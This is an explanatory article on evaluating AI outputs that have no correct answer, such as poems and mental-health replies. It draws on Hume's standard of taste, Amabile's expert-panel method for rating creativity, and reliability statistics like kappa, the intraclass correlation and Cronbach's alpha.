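# Judging AI outputs that have no correct answer, with methods from creativity research, music competitions and wine judging

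## What it means to judge without a correct answer

Much of what people ask of AI systems has no correct answer. A computer can test code or check a sum because the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Evaluators call such an answer ground truth. There is no ground truth for a poem, a research proposal, personal advice or the character a chatbot shows in conversation. To measure the quality of these outputs, developers collect verdicts from experts or from a model judge, a language model that scores outputs in a person's place. Researchers on creativity, music and wine have relied on expert verdicts for much longer, and over several decades they have tested when those verdicts can be trusted.

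Suppose a user tells a chatbot they feel hopeless. The reply is kind, proposes one small step for the day and recommends seeing a therapist, but it doesn't mention that the adviser is a machine without a licence. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate how well 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages respected the limits of what an AI should do. Expert A thought a reply kept proper boundaries if it did not pose as therapy and pointed to professional help. Expert C gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. By those standards, the reply above would get about a 4 out of 5 from Expert A and a 2 from Expert C. Of the 170 replies that Expert A scored 4 on boundaries, Expert C scored 163 at 2, even though both had attended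 the same 90-minute training session and used the same written description of each score.

A follow-up might support one score over the other by showing whether users who received such replies went on to find help, or the profession might settle the matter with a rule about disclosure. The remaining psychiatrist, Expert B, told Jafari and colleagues that "there's no blood test for a good response," and they see both scores as defensible.

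### Why the answer key is missing

Some questions have a correct answer that is slow or expensive to find. A laboratory can find out whether a research idea will work by spending a year on it. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) gives the example of an invented diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population. People who judge such things are making forecasts, which can be checked later. The Unjournal, which has experts evaluate research papers, asks its evaluators to predict how prestigious a journal will publish each paper, on a scale from 0 to 5. Reinstein (2025), in *Unjournal data update*, identifies this as the only question on the form with an observable answer. A later outcome like this is an external check, meaning evidence from outside the panel that its verdicts track quality. The check may be imperfect,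 since a journal's decision is itself the verdict of an editor and a few referees.

No future event will reveal whether a poem is good. If "good" means more than one reader's pleasure, it means something like "valued by people who know poetry". Those people's agreement is then part of what makes the poem good, as well as evidence that it is. A single reader can still be wrong, by missing an allusion or misreading the form. It is harder to say what it would mean for all informed readers to be wrong, except that a later or wider community came to disagree.

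Some requests have several acceptable answers. Suppose someone asks what to say to a brother who wants a third loan. Lending, refusing and offering to go through the bills together could each be sound advice, depending on facts the adviser doesn't know and on how much the person values money, honesty and peace in the family. Judges can still reject bad answers, but there may be no single best one (researchers call this rating indeterminacy). Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, notes that an open-ended task has too many correct responses for anyone to list. Even a strong consensus may reflect only a local custom. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) examined posts on a Reddit relationship-advice forum where commenters largely agreed that the person should leave. The language model's advice on these posts validated feelings and hedged. The paper treats the forum's directness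 as that community's norm and does not call it a universal ideal of good advice.

A single reply can raise all of these difficulties. Expert A pointed out that telling someone "you're doing fine" may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years, so the harm may become clear only long after the reply is rated. Expert B observed that the same reply could suit one patient and harm another, and that two raters may be picturing different people.

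AI developers have made their fastest progress on tasks with outputs that can be checked. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well, needs a score for every attempt. In mathematics and code, reference answers and executable tests provide these scores easily. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) reports that the method has made substantial progress in these areas but is difficult to extend to open-ended work. Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. Advice about a brother does badly on most of these criteria. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy likewise describes AI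 advancing rapidly on checkable tasks, possibly past the best experts, while lagging on creative and strategic ones.

In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* roughly estimated how AIs' time horizon varies with the kind of task. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. It appeared to be around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to verify and need no new ideas than on the standard task suite of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. This estimate rests partly on the author's own trials. AIs' taste and judgment were improving substantially more slowly.

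Checkability may not fully explain the lag. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used a language model to grade METR's tasks on about 25 features, including ease of checking, and found almost no link between these features and where AI did unexpectedly well. But every task in that suite can be graded automatically, so checkability varied little across the comparison. Some of the lag may also come from crude measurement. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports on 12 models, spanning three years, that were given the same research-reproduction task. It finds steady partial progress that a useful-or-not verdict would have hidden. Seeing such progress takes graded judgment, so it still matters whether the judges can be trusted.

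### Repeatability, agreement and validity

Three properties of verdicts matter, and people often confuse them. Repeatability is how closely one judge's verdicts match when they judge the same item more than once. Agreement is how closely different judges' verdicts on the same items match. Validity is whether the verdicts measure the quality they are meant to measure.

An invented example shows how they can differ. Two judges rank four chatbot replies on Monday and again on Friday, giving 4 to the best and 1 to the worst, without being told that the replies are the same. A follow-up finds that the first reply helped its reader most and each subsequent reply helped less than the one before, so a perfect judge would have written 4, 3, 2, 1.

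| What fails | Judge 1, Monday | Judge 1, Friday | Judge 2, Monday | Judge 2, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| Agreement | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| Validity | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Where repeatability fails, the two judges give identical scores in each session, but Friday's scores have zero correlation with Monday's. Something in the room may have influenced both judges in the same way, such as the order of the replies or an early number that pulled later ones toward it (anchoring). An organiser who measured only agreement between the judges would miss the problem. The two-day averages, 3.5, 3, 2 and 1.5, still put the replies in the right order.

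Where agreement fails, each judge is perfectly consistent, but their scores have zero correlation. One may be scoring warmth and the other practicality, while the replies that help have some of both. Averaging their scores again puts the replies in the right order, so discarding either judge as an outlier would make the result worse.

A panel's judgments can be invalid even when every statistic it can compute from its own ratings is perfect. For example, two judges might agree completely because they both favour long replies, even though the long replies helped least. Only a follow-up on which replies helped would show that the judges share a bias.

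Reinstein gives the usual argument for measuring agreement anyway, which is that two evaluators' scores will correlate with each other if both correlate with reality. The converse fails, because shared prejudices and misreadings also produce correlation. The argument is sound as a rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. In the middle row of the table, the judges' scores correlate with the outcome at 0.6 and 0.8 but with each other at zero. Two judges' scores are certain to correlate with each other only if the squares of their correlations with reality add up to more than one, and here they add up to exactly one. Low agreement is therefore a warning about a panel, but it doesn't prove that its members' scores are unrelated to reality.

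Model judges can also be consistent without being right. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which including worked examples in the prompt raised the consistency of GPT-4's verdicts from 65 to 77.5 percent, but adds that a consistent judge may be making the same mistakes every time.

Validity also depends on which quality raters are asked to judge. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked teachers, fitness coaches and others used to giving advice to compare replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline. One comparison included human comments and GPT-4o replies, both revised by a language model. The revised human comments led when raters chose the best reply overall, but the revised GPT-4o replies led when raters considered long-term benefit, which they had to predict.

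Many studies measure only one of these properties. Jafari and colleagues had each psychiatrist score each reply once, so we don't know whether the psychiatrists would give the same scores again. This hardly matters for boundaries, where Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies the same score, a 2. On questions with more mixed scores, some of the apparent disagreement between clinical philosophies could come from individual judges scoring inconsistently.

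### Putting numbers on agreement

Raw percentages flatter judges, because some matches happen by luck. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed rate of agreement, subtracts the rate expected by chance, and divides by the most that judges could have gained over chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than luck. In Reinstein's illustration, two evaluators who pick a journal tier at random from the whole numbers 0 to 5 match one time in six. If they matched half the time, kappa would be (0.50 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or about 0.4. The correction for luck is largest when one verdict dominates. Two judges who each approve 95 percent of replies will match on 90.5 percent of them by luck, so 92 percent agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.16.

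The same two judges can agree much more on one question than on another, so a report that they agreed means little unless it specifies the question. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, had two experts rate 60 replies. Their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user. The margin of error on the lower figure ran from 0.04 to 0.64.

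For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items rather than from judges or noise. Jafari and colleagues pooled all eight of their questions and found an ICC of 0.269 for a single psychiatrist, so about 27 percent of the variation came from differences between the replies and the rest from disagreement and error. On boundaries, the ICC was 0.087. Under a common convention, any ICC below 0.40 is poor.

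The version of the ICC they used counts a difference in severity as disagreement. If one judge always scores a point below another, both still put the items in the same order. That difference is harmless when picking the best reply, but serious when deciding which replies are safe enough to release. The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. If the true differences between replies have the same variance as the judges' noise, the ICC is 0.5. If the same judges, with the same noise, score replies that are half as spread out, the true variance is a quarter as large and the ICC falls to 0.2, because the replies are harder to tell apart.

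Cronbach's alpha estimates something else, the reliability of a whole panel's average score. It rises as similar judges join, even if any two of them agree no better than before, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows why. Think of each judge's score as a part that all the judges share plus a part peculiar to that judge. If scores have a variance of 1 and the correlation between single judges is r, the shared part has variance r and the private part 1 − r. Averaging k judges leaves the shared part alone and shrinks the variance of the private part to (1 − r) / k, because independent quirks cancel out. The shared part's portion of what remains is the reliability of the mean:

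reliability of the mean of k judges = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r = 0.2, the average score of ten judges has a reliability of 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71, and the average of a hundred has 20 / 20.8, or about 0.96. Any two of these judges still barely agree. If scores follow a bell curve, two judges will put a random pair of items in the same order 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Two separate panels of a hundred would do so about 91 percent of the time. The psychiatrists' results fit the formula, since r = 0.269 and k = 3 give 0.525, the figure Jafari and colleagues report for the average of all three.

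The formula also runs backwards, from a panel's alpha to the agreement between single judges:

r = alpha / (k − (k − 1)alpha)

An alpha of 0.90 implies an average correlation of 0.75 between pairs of judges when there are three judges, but only 0.31 when there are twenty. Readers can therefore learn little about how closely individual judges agree from an alpha reported without the number of judges.

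Averaging also affects comparisons between people and models. In *What Users Cannot See*, two model judges matched the mean of the two experts with kappas from 0.63 to 0.72, while the experts' kappa with each other on endorsement was 0.40. The paper warns against concluding that the models judged better than the experts. A mean contains less individual noise than one person's scores, so it is easier to match.

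The formula assumes that the parts of the scores unique to each judge are independent, and it doesn't test what the shared part measures. A hundred judges who all overrate long replies will produce a very precise measurement of length. When judges divide into camps, averaging can also produce a score that matches neither camp's standard, such as a 3 from Expert A's 4 and Expert C's 2. Jafari and colleagues argue that choosing to average is a policy decision that only looks like neutral arithmetic. At the level of agreement they measured, using eleven psychiatrists would raise the reliability of the mean to 0.80, but whether a chatbot must say it is a machine would remain just as disputed.

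### Hume's standard of taste

The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that people treat tastes as equal only when the works are close in merit. He thought beauty lay in the mind of the beholder, which seems to make every taste as good as any other, but he also thought anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton would look absurd. The ICC similarly falls as the items become more alike.

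Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one taste could be better than another. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. One says it is good except for a hint of leather, the other says it is good except for a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both. When they empty the cask, they find an old key on a leather thong. The kinsmen had named different faults and both were right, much like the judges in the middle row of the table. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, only much harder to prove, so a verdict can be valid even when no external check is available to confirm it.

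For most works of art there is no key to find, and Hume turned to the judges themselves. He gave five marks of a good one:

- delicacy, the ability to perceive small ingredients in a mixture;
- practice in the particular art, including more than one look at the work;
- comparison with other works of different kinds and degrees of merit;
- freedom from prejudice, including friendship or enmity toward the author;
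- good sense, which grasps how the parts serve the purpose of the whole.

Few people have all five. The joint verdict of those who do is, in his words, "the true standard of taste and beauty". In psychology, Teresa Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT) applies a similar idea, measuring creativity by the independent ratings of people who know the field.

The best-known objection is that the account is circular, because it defines good works as those that true critics endorse and true critics as the people who endorse good works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, earlier commentators raised this objection, while more recent ones tend to see a regress. The five marks avoid the circularity because they can be used to identify critics without relying on their verdicts, but somebody must then judge whether a critic's perception is delicate enough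 or whether the critic has made the right comparisons.

Hume asked how to tell true critics from pretenders and answered that this is a question of fact, open to evidence and argument. His answer works better for some qualities of a good critic than for others. An organiser can count years of practice, hide the author's name to limit prejudice, or test delicacy with adulterated wine. Good sense and skill at comparison are harder to establish without already trusting someone's taste. Hume also appealed to time, since Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in eighteenth-century Paris, but a developer comparing two versions of a chatbot cannot wait that long.

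Hume did not expect good judges to agree about everything. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and people of different countries respond to different manners. He wrote that where such differences are blameless on both sides, we look for a common standard in vain. Scholars dispute how far this goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some readings on which even the best critics will sometimes disagree and others on which ideal critics never would. On either reading, someone has to separate blameless differences from prejudice, which can be hard. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that their psychiatrists' ratings partly reflected prior views on whether AI belongs in mental-health care at all, and they describe those views as both a limitation of the study and a meaningful part of the disagreement.

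## How Amabile's expert panels measured the creativity of collages

In the late 1970s the psychologist Teresa Amabile began studying how rewards, competition and surveillance affect creativity. She could control those conditions in a laboratory, but she had no good way to score what people made. According to Amabile and Pillemer, the most prominent creativity research of the time compared celebrated architects, mathematicians and writers with less accomplished peers. Amabile instead needed a way to judge which of two collages was more creative.

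Paper-and-pencil tests of creativity already existed, most notably the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. Such tests ask people, for example, to complete a picture or list unusual uses for a brick. Their designers wanted to measure lasting differences between individuals. *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012) explains that Amabile needed to minimize such differences because they obscure comparisons between groups. The tests also had doubtful validity. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) points out that people scored higher when testers merely told them that creative answers would be valued, and that researchers had validated many of the leading tests against one another. Scoring rules that looked objective often came from the test author's intuition.

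Amabile published her replacement, the CAT, in 1982. It rests on two definitions. The conceptual definition describes a creative product as a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task. The operational definition, which specifies how to measure creativity, counts a product as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative" (quoted in Cseh and Jeffries, 2019, *A Scattered CAT*). By "appropriate observers" she meant people who know the field. An experimenter who uses the operational definition has to choose suitable judges and check whether they agree, but doesn't have to decide what makes a collage creative.

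### The collages and their judges

Each participant gets the same cardboard, glue and set of coloured paper shapes, and has about 15 minutes to make a design that "makes them feel silly". Almost anyone can glue down paper shapes, so collages depend less on training than drawings do, and the experimenter can be more confident that the experiment caused any difference between groups.

Children and undergraduates made the first collages. In one experiment, Amabile had girls aged 7 to 11 make collages at one of two parties. One group competed for prizes, while the other expected a raffle. Artists later rated the competing girls' collages as less creative. Jeffries counts 423 people who made collages, poems or stories in the first five years of this research, and 125 who judged them.

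In the 1982 studies, psychologists, art teachers and artists rated children's collages. Cseh and Jeffries report a reliability of 0.73 for the psychologists and 0.88 for the art teachers, with the artists in between. The difference may reflect panel size rather than closer agreement among the teachers, because the panels in those studies ranged from 3 to 21 judges and reliability rises with the number of judges. For example, if any two judges' ratings correlate at 0.25, a panel of eight has a reliability of 0.73 and a panel of 21 has one of 0.88. Amabile found that artists were not clearly better judges than nonartists, and thought collages might be simple enough that most people know something about them.

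Other early panels did about as well. Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, cite 21 studies of collages, poems and stories in which Amabile found reliabilities from 0.72 to 0.93. Her panels averaged just over ten judges. For a panel of ten, those reliabilities imply an average correlation between pairs of judges of about 0.2 to 0.57, so at the lower end the panel was reliable even though its judges agreed only loosely with each other.

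### The rules and the reasons for them

*Social Influences on Creativity* (Amabile, 1984) describes a panel of ten poets who judged poems by 48 students. Each student wrote a five-line poem that began and ended with the word "Joy". The poets came from a university English department and had at least three years' experience writing poetry. Each received a booklet of the typed poems and the instructions the students had followed. The poets sat in one room but worked separately. They read all the poems first, then rated each one by marking a line that ran from low to high creativity. Each poet rated the poems in a different random order. The panel's reliability was 0.87.

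The judges must know the field because people learn its standards slowly, through exposure, and often can't put them into words. Hennessey and colleagues ask only that judges know the field well enough to have formed some implicit criteria, and that they all have roughly equal experience. Far more people meet that standard for collages than for physics, and judges of collages needn't be distinguished artists.

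Judges work alone because a persuasive colleague could sway them into agreeing. For a similar reason, they get no criteria or training. Earlier researchers had often given judges a definition of creativity or taught them to agree. High agreement then showed that the judges could follow instructions, but it was unclear whether they had recognised creativity for themselves.

The judges rate the works against one another rather than against the best art they know. Compared with a Picasso, nearly every child's collage would get the lowest mark, so the scores couldn't distinguish one collage from another. Because the ratings are relative, a score has no meaning outside the set. Baer and McKool note that a poem could look highly creative among ordinary poems and much less so among better ones.

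Showing each judge the collages in a separate random order guards against order effects, which are changes in an item's score caused by when a judge sees it. If all the judges see the same order and tire towards the end, they will give the last collages similar marks, which will count as agreement in the statistics. With separate random orders, tiredness affects each judge's marks for different collages, and the errors largely cancel out in the average.

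The last rule is that, for tasks researchers haven't used before, judges should also rate technical skill and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal, because they may be calling a work creative when they merely like it or admire its finish. In one of Amabile's collage studies, creativity correlated at 0.81 with novel use of materials and 0.43 with aesthetic appeal, but at only 0.13 with technical goodness and at −0.26 with neatness. She also ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together, on 23 ratings and found one group around creativity and another around technical goodness.

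This is good evidence that the artists weren't just rewarding neat work. The evidence is weaker for liking, because the 0.43 correlation could mean that appeal influenced the creativity scores, or that creative collages were more appealing. Creativity and technical goodness also weren't as distinct in every task. Their correlation was as high as 0.77 elsewhere in the 1982 studies.

After the judges rate the works, the researcher checks the reliability of their ratings. A reliability of 0.70 or more usually counts as acceptable, and the researcher may then average the judges' scores for each work.

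### Telling designers to ignore technique

Graphic design posed a problem for the rule against giving judges criteria. *A CAT with caveats* (Jeffries, 2015) reported reliabilities from two pilot studies of only 0.56 for T-shirt graphics and 0.69 for designs made from a single word. The judges seemed to differ over how much technical polish should count. Some works were hand-drawn sketches and others were finished on a computer, and a designer judging a rough sketch could admire its idea or mark it down for its lettering.

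For the main study, Jeffries recruited 16 professional designers with 7 to 35 years' experience. They rated 60 works by 30 students. Each student made one "type" piece and one "image" piece. For the type piece, students chose a word and conveyed its meaning through the lettering. One stretched the last letter of "Saw" into a row of teeth. For the image piece, students set two pictures side by side to make an interesting connection. One put a spiral shell next to a satellite photograph of a tornado.

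For each task, eight designers got the usual instructions, which told them to use their own sense of what is more or less creative. The other eight got the same instructions with a different opening, which said that creativity probably overlaps with qualities such as aesthetic appeal and technical execution, but asked them to rate the works "solely on the basis of their creativity". All the judges looked through the works once, sorted them into low, medium and high, and gave each a score from 1 to 6.

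The last column of this table converts each panel's alpha into the average correlation between two of its judges.

| Task | Instructions | Alpha, eight judges | Two single judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Usual | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Type | Creativity only | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Image | Usual | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Image | Creativity only | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Judges given the added instruction agreed more in both tasks, but Jeffries calls the differences slight, and chance could explain them. With 30 works and eight judges, a standard 95 percent interval around an alpha of 0.73 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.85. The instruction also can't explain the improvement over the pilots, because the panels with the usual instructions also had alphas above 0.70. Among other changes since the pilots, Jeffries had used the students' grades to pick five works at each of six levels of quality, and a wider spread of quality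 makes agreement easier.

It is more important to know whether the instruction changed what the judges measured than whether it raised alpha. The two panels' average scores can help show whether it did. If both panels measure the same quality, their averages should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.77 for both tasks. The correlation was 0.82 on the type task, so the panels ranked the works as similarly as the noise in their scores allowed. It was 0.62 on the image task, where the designers who set technique aside may have been judging something slightly different, although with only 30 works the gap could be chance.

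Jeffries puts more weight on the correlation between students' scores for type and for images, which was 0.43 under the creativity-only instructions and 0.11 under the usual ones. He argues that only the creativity-only scores can sensibly be added up into a single measure of a student's creativity in graphic design. That is reasonable if such a general ability exists. But Baer and McKool report that creativity in one field predicts very little about creativity in another, so a low correlation between two tasks isn't always a sign of bad measurement.

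In a follow-up study, *Design Creativity, Technical Execution and Aesthetic Appeal* (Jeffries, Zamenopoulos and Green, 2017), eight designers' ratings had an alpha of 0.92. The researcher gave them the creativity-only instruction in writing and repeated it aloud. But the 32 works came from people ranging from complete novices to designers with 35 years' experience. That range could explain much of the increase in alpha, and no second panel rated the works under the usual instructions.

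Telling judges what to leave out interferes less with their judgment than telling them what creativity is, because the designers still had to decide for themselves which works were creative. But the exclusion isn't neutral, since a designer might reasonably think that the craft of a finished poster is part of what makes it creative. The safest course is to give each version of the instructions to some of the judges, as Jeffries did in 2015, so that readers can see how the wording affected the ratings.

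Hennessey and colleagues describe an experiment that departed further from the rule. Dollinger and Shafran showed nonexperts 16 drawings along with the scores that experts had given them. The nonexperts then rated a new set of drawings, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the experts'. Training nonexperts this way could save experts a great deal of time, but the nonexperts' ratings can't serve as a second opinion because they learned the standard from the experts.

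### Whether agreement is enough

Hennessey and colleagues hold that, in this method, agreement between judges is by definition equivalent to validity. If appropriate judges independently agree that a product is highly creative, "then it can and must be accepted as such". Critics object that this makes agreement count as creativity by definition. Even if informed opinion is part of what makes a work creative, a reliability figure can't show that the judges are agreeing about creativity rather than some other quality.

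Amabile advised researchers to choose the number of judges largely by how many they need to reach acceptable agreement, usually 0.70 for the panel's average. A panel of 21 judges can reach that threshold even if their individual scores correlate at only 0.1. High agreement on the average therefore doesn't show that the measure is valid, since researchers can raise it by adding judges.

In one of Hennessey's own experiments, judges agreed with one another even though information about the makers' ages influenced their ratings. Three groups of undergraduates rated the same collages, some made by children and some by adults. One group was told the makers' true ages, another was given the ages reversed, and the third was given no ages. Agreement was high within all three groups, but the two given ages, true or false, rated the collages as more creative than the third did. Adults' collages falsely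 labeled as children's received the highest ratings. The reliability of any one group's ratings would not have revealed this effect. A bias that raised every score equally would leave the ranking intact, and the CAT is meant to provide only a ranking, but a researcher can't assume that a bias will be so even.

Baer and McKool defend the method by comparing it to the way Nobel committees work, which is to ask experts rather than fill in a rubric or count points for originality. They argue that there is no more valid measure of a scientific theory at any given time than the collective opinion of scientists in that area. They accept that experts disagree and that later generations overturn verdicts, but they think this matters little for a student's poem or collage, which is unlikely to be at the cutting edge of a field.

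This is a good argument against replacing experts with a creativity test, because someone would have to ask experts whether the test was valid. It is less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular panel. A Nobel committee can see what other scientists have done with a discovery since its publication, while the judges of a collage have only the collage. Jeffries also noted that professional juries often debate and compromise near the end of judging, which the CAT forbids.

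The defence also assumes that researchers follow the procedure, and many don't. Cseh and Jeffries found one study with two judges for 439 engineering designs and another with 134 members of the public for two mobile phone products. Researchers used rating scales of three to ten points, often without explaining why. In one dataset, each judge appears to have made about 3,564 ratings. Researchers don't always report whether judges compared the works with one another or with the wider field, although Amabile considered the distinction vital. Cseh and Jeffries knew of no study that had tested how many works a judge can compare at once.

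Haiying Long and Jue Wang reviewed 84 studies that used subjective ratings of creativity. Most focused on whether the judges were consistent, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid* (2022). The studies rarely made clear whether a high score meant that a judge found the work creative or simply liked it. Those that tested validity mostly correlated creativity ratings with other ratings. Creativity ratings correlated strongly with novelty ratings, as they should, but there was only weak evidence that judges could separate creativity from technical goodness and liking. Long and Wang want researchers to study the technique further and use other methods alongside it, rather than abandon it.

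The best external checks come from the experiments for which Amabile invented the method. In the "Joy" study, half the students believed that expert judges would evaluate their poems and send them the results. The ten poets gave these students' poems clearly lower creativity ratings. A second experiment, with collages, found the same effect, and Amabile (1985) cites an earlier one in which artists gave lower ratings to artwork by women who expected evaluation. The panels saw only the finished products, but their ratings picked up a difference in how people had worked, in the direction that Amabile's theory predicted. Random noise couldn't produce this result, but a general decline in quality could, if nervous writers produced clumsier poems and the poets marked them down for it.

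Baer and McKool write that students who practised poetry-related skills went on to write more creative poems but not more creative short stories. If the judges had been responding to general effort or confidence, they might have rated the stories higher too.

Hennessey and colleagues report that in workplaces, supervisors' ratings of employees correlate with some objective measures of creativity, such as the number of invention disclosures, the reports employees file when they think they have invented something. But most of these studies use one supervisor, who knows the employee and may well have seen the disclosures. This breaks the CAT's rules on independence, so the studies only indirectly support using a panel of strangers to judge collages. The collages themselves have no later outcome against which to check the panel's ratings.

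### Copying the procedure for AI outputs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new round of training has made a chatbot's poems less creative. To follow Amabile's procedure closely, the developer would first give the versions from before and after the training the same request, say for a five-line poem on "Joy", with the same length limit and settings. The developer would then collect 30 poems from each version without picking favourites, remove anything that identified the source, and shuffle all the poems together.

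Ten people who know poetry would then read all 60 poems before scoring any. Each would work alone, in a different random order, and rate the poems against one another for creativity, with no definition of the word. They would also rate technical skill and appeal, for a total of 1,800 ratings. The developer would check the panel's reliability and whether the creativity ratings were distinct from the other two before averaging the scores and comparing the two versions. Because of Hennessey's result with age labels, the report should disclose what the judges knew or guessed about who wrote the poems.

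Jafari and colleagues' study of mental-health replies, like much evaluation of AI, took nearly the opposite approach, giving its psychiatrists shared training and written descriptions of each score. Even so, their single-judge ICC of 0.269 is close to the correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 between Jeffries's designers, who had no such training. The two measures aren't strictly comparable. The designers' panels look much more reliable mainly because they had eight members rather than three.

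Amabile's method would work less well for those replies than for poems. Her definition depends on agreement among judges, so it gives no score when they split, as the psychiatrists did over boundaries. The ratings are also relative, so they could identify the best of 60 replies without showing that any was safe to send.

Relative scores also can't track progress by themselves, because a 5 from this year's panel may not mean the same as a 5 from last year's. Baer and McKool suggest that teachers who want to grade different classes by the same standard mix in a handful of works that earlier judges have already rated for creativity. A developer could do the same by adding some of the old poems, unmarked, to every new batch.

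## Poems judged by experts, novices and language models

Some researchers have had college students judge poems instead of experts. Ten experts are hard to recruit and may expect payment, while many students are available and will rate poems for course credit. This works only if students and experts value the same things in a poem.

*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 205 poems by college students. Each student had ten minutes to write a SciFaiku, a haiku-style science-fiction poem with three lines and fewer than 17 syllables. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated all the poems for creativity under the CAT's rules.

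The students' ratings had a higher alpha than the poets' (0.935 against 0.832) because there were more than ten times as many students. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse gives an average correlation of 0.33 between two poets and only 0.12 between two students. Ten students would have an alpha of 0.575, and it would take about 37 students to match the reliability of ten poets.

Even with 106 students, the students' average correlated at only 0.22 with the poets' average. Both averages were fairly reliable, so noise explains little of the disagreement. Without noise, the correlation would rise to about 0.24. The students shared a standard that mostly differed from the poets'.

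The students also seem to have rated the poems more generously, with an average of 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. That comparison is unreliable, because the scale ran from 1 to 6 and the students' highest reported average for a poem is 6.88. The students may have used a different scale, or the data may contain an error. A different scale would not by itself change the correlation.

Kaufman and colleagues don't conclude that the students were wrong. They compare the students to the People's Choice Awards and the experts to the Academy Awards, and point out that a studio trying to predict ticket sales might prefer the public's opinion. They also doubt that prize-winning poets are always the best judges of beginners' work, and suggest that creative writing teachers might be better because they read so much of it. By the same reasoning, a company whose chatbot writes birthday verses should probably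 ask people who send birthday cards to judge them, though it would need poets to find out whether the chatbot can write a poem that poets would admire.

The poets may also have agreed partly because the researchers recruited them through a website for alumni of a poetry workshop. People who studied at the same workshop may share tastes that other poets don't.

### Teachers, gifted students and film buffs

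Some people know a field without having a reputation in it, which places them between the poets and the students. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues call them quasi-experts in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (2013). The researchers recruited 41 quasi-experts to rate 205 short stories that ten professional writers and 106 college students had already rated, and they reviewed earlier comparisons in other fields. The table shows how closely each group's average ratings followed the experts'.

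| Work | Judges | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | 106 college students | 0.22 |
| Poems | Gifted high school students | 0.78 |
| Short stories | 106 college students | 0.72 |
| Short stories | 10 English majors training to teach | 0.77 |
| Short stories | 10 future elementary teachers | 0.80 |
| Short stories | 9 English teachers | 0.86 |
| Short stories | 12 students doing creativity research | 0.91 |
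| Films | College students | 0.43 |
| Films | Users of the film site IMDb | 0.72 |
| Mousetrap designs | 274 psychology students | 0.29 |
| Mousetrap designs | 31 first-year engineering students | 0.52 |

For stories, nine English teachers were a better substitute for the writers than 106 college students were. Random groups of ten students did worse still, with correlations that averaged 0.56 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.76 depending on who was in the group.

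Literary training doesn't fully explain which groups did best. The students who researched creativity came closest to the writers, and the future elementary teachers did slightly better than the English majors. Practice at comparing many pieces of amateur work may matter as much as knowledge of literature, though the groups are too small to show whether it does.

College students did far better on stories than on poems, perhaps because most people have read many stories but little contemporary poetry. The gifted students, who were very interested in writing, did about as well on poems as on stories.

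Kaufman and colleagues conclude that quasi-experts can stand in for experts on stories but not in a field like engineering, which has a more codified body of knowledge. This is plausible, but the mousetrap study is weak evidence for it. There were only five mousetraps, so a standard 95 percent interval around the engineering students' correlation of 0.52 runs from about −0.67 to 0.96. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the field from the effect of training, since some of the story judges were working teachers and the engineering judges were first-year university students.

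More expertise doesn't always bring more agreement either. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study of children's musical compositions in which three composers agreed so little that the researcher couldn't use their ratings, while music teachers agreed with one another and with music theorists. Three composers is a very small sample, but teachers may share an idea of what makes a child's composition good, while composers may each favor their own style.

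A new art form may have no settled standard for anyone to learn. In *Evaluating digital poetry*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2016) asked graduate students in experimental digital media to judge recent digital poems. The students agreed on the best and the worst but not on the rest, and the researchers doubted that the CAT alone was suitable for such work.

### Choosing judges by severity and discrimination

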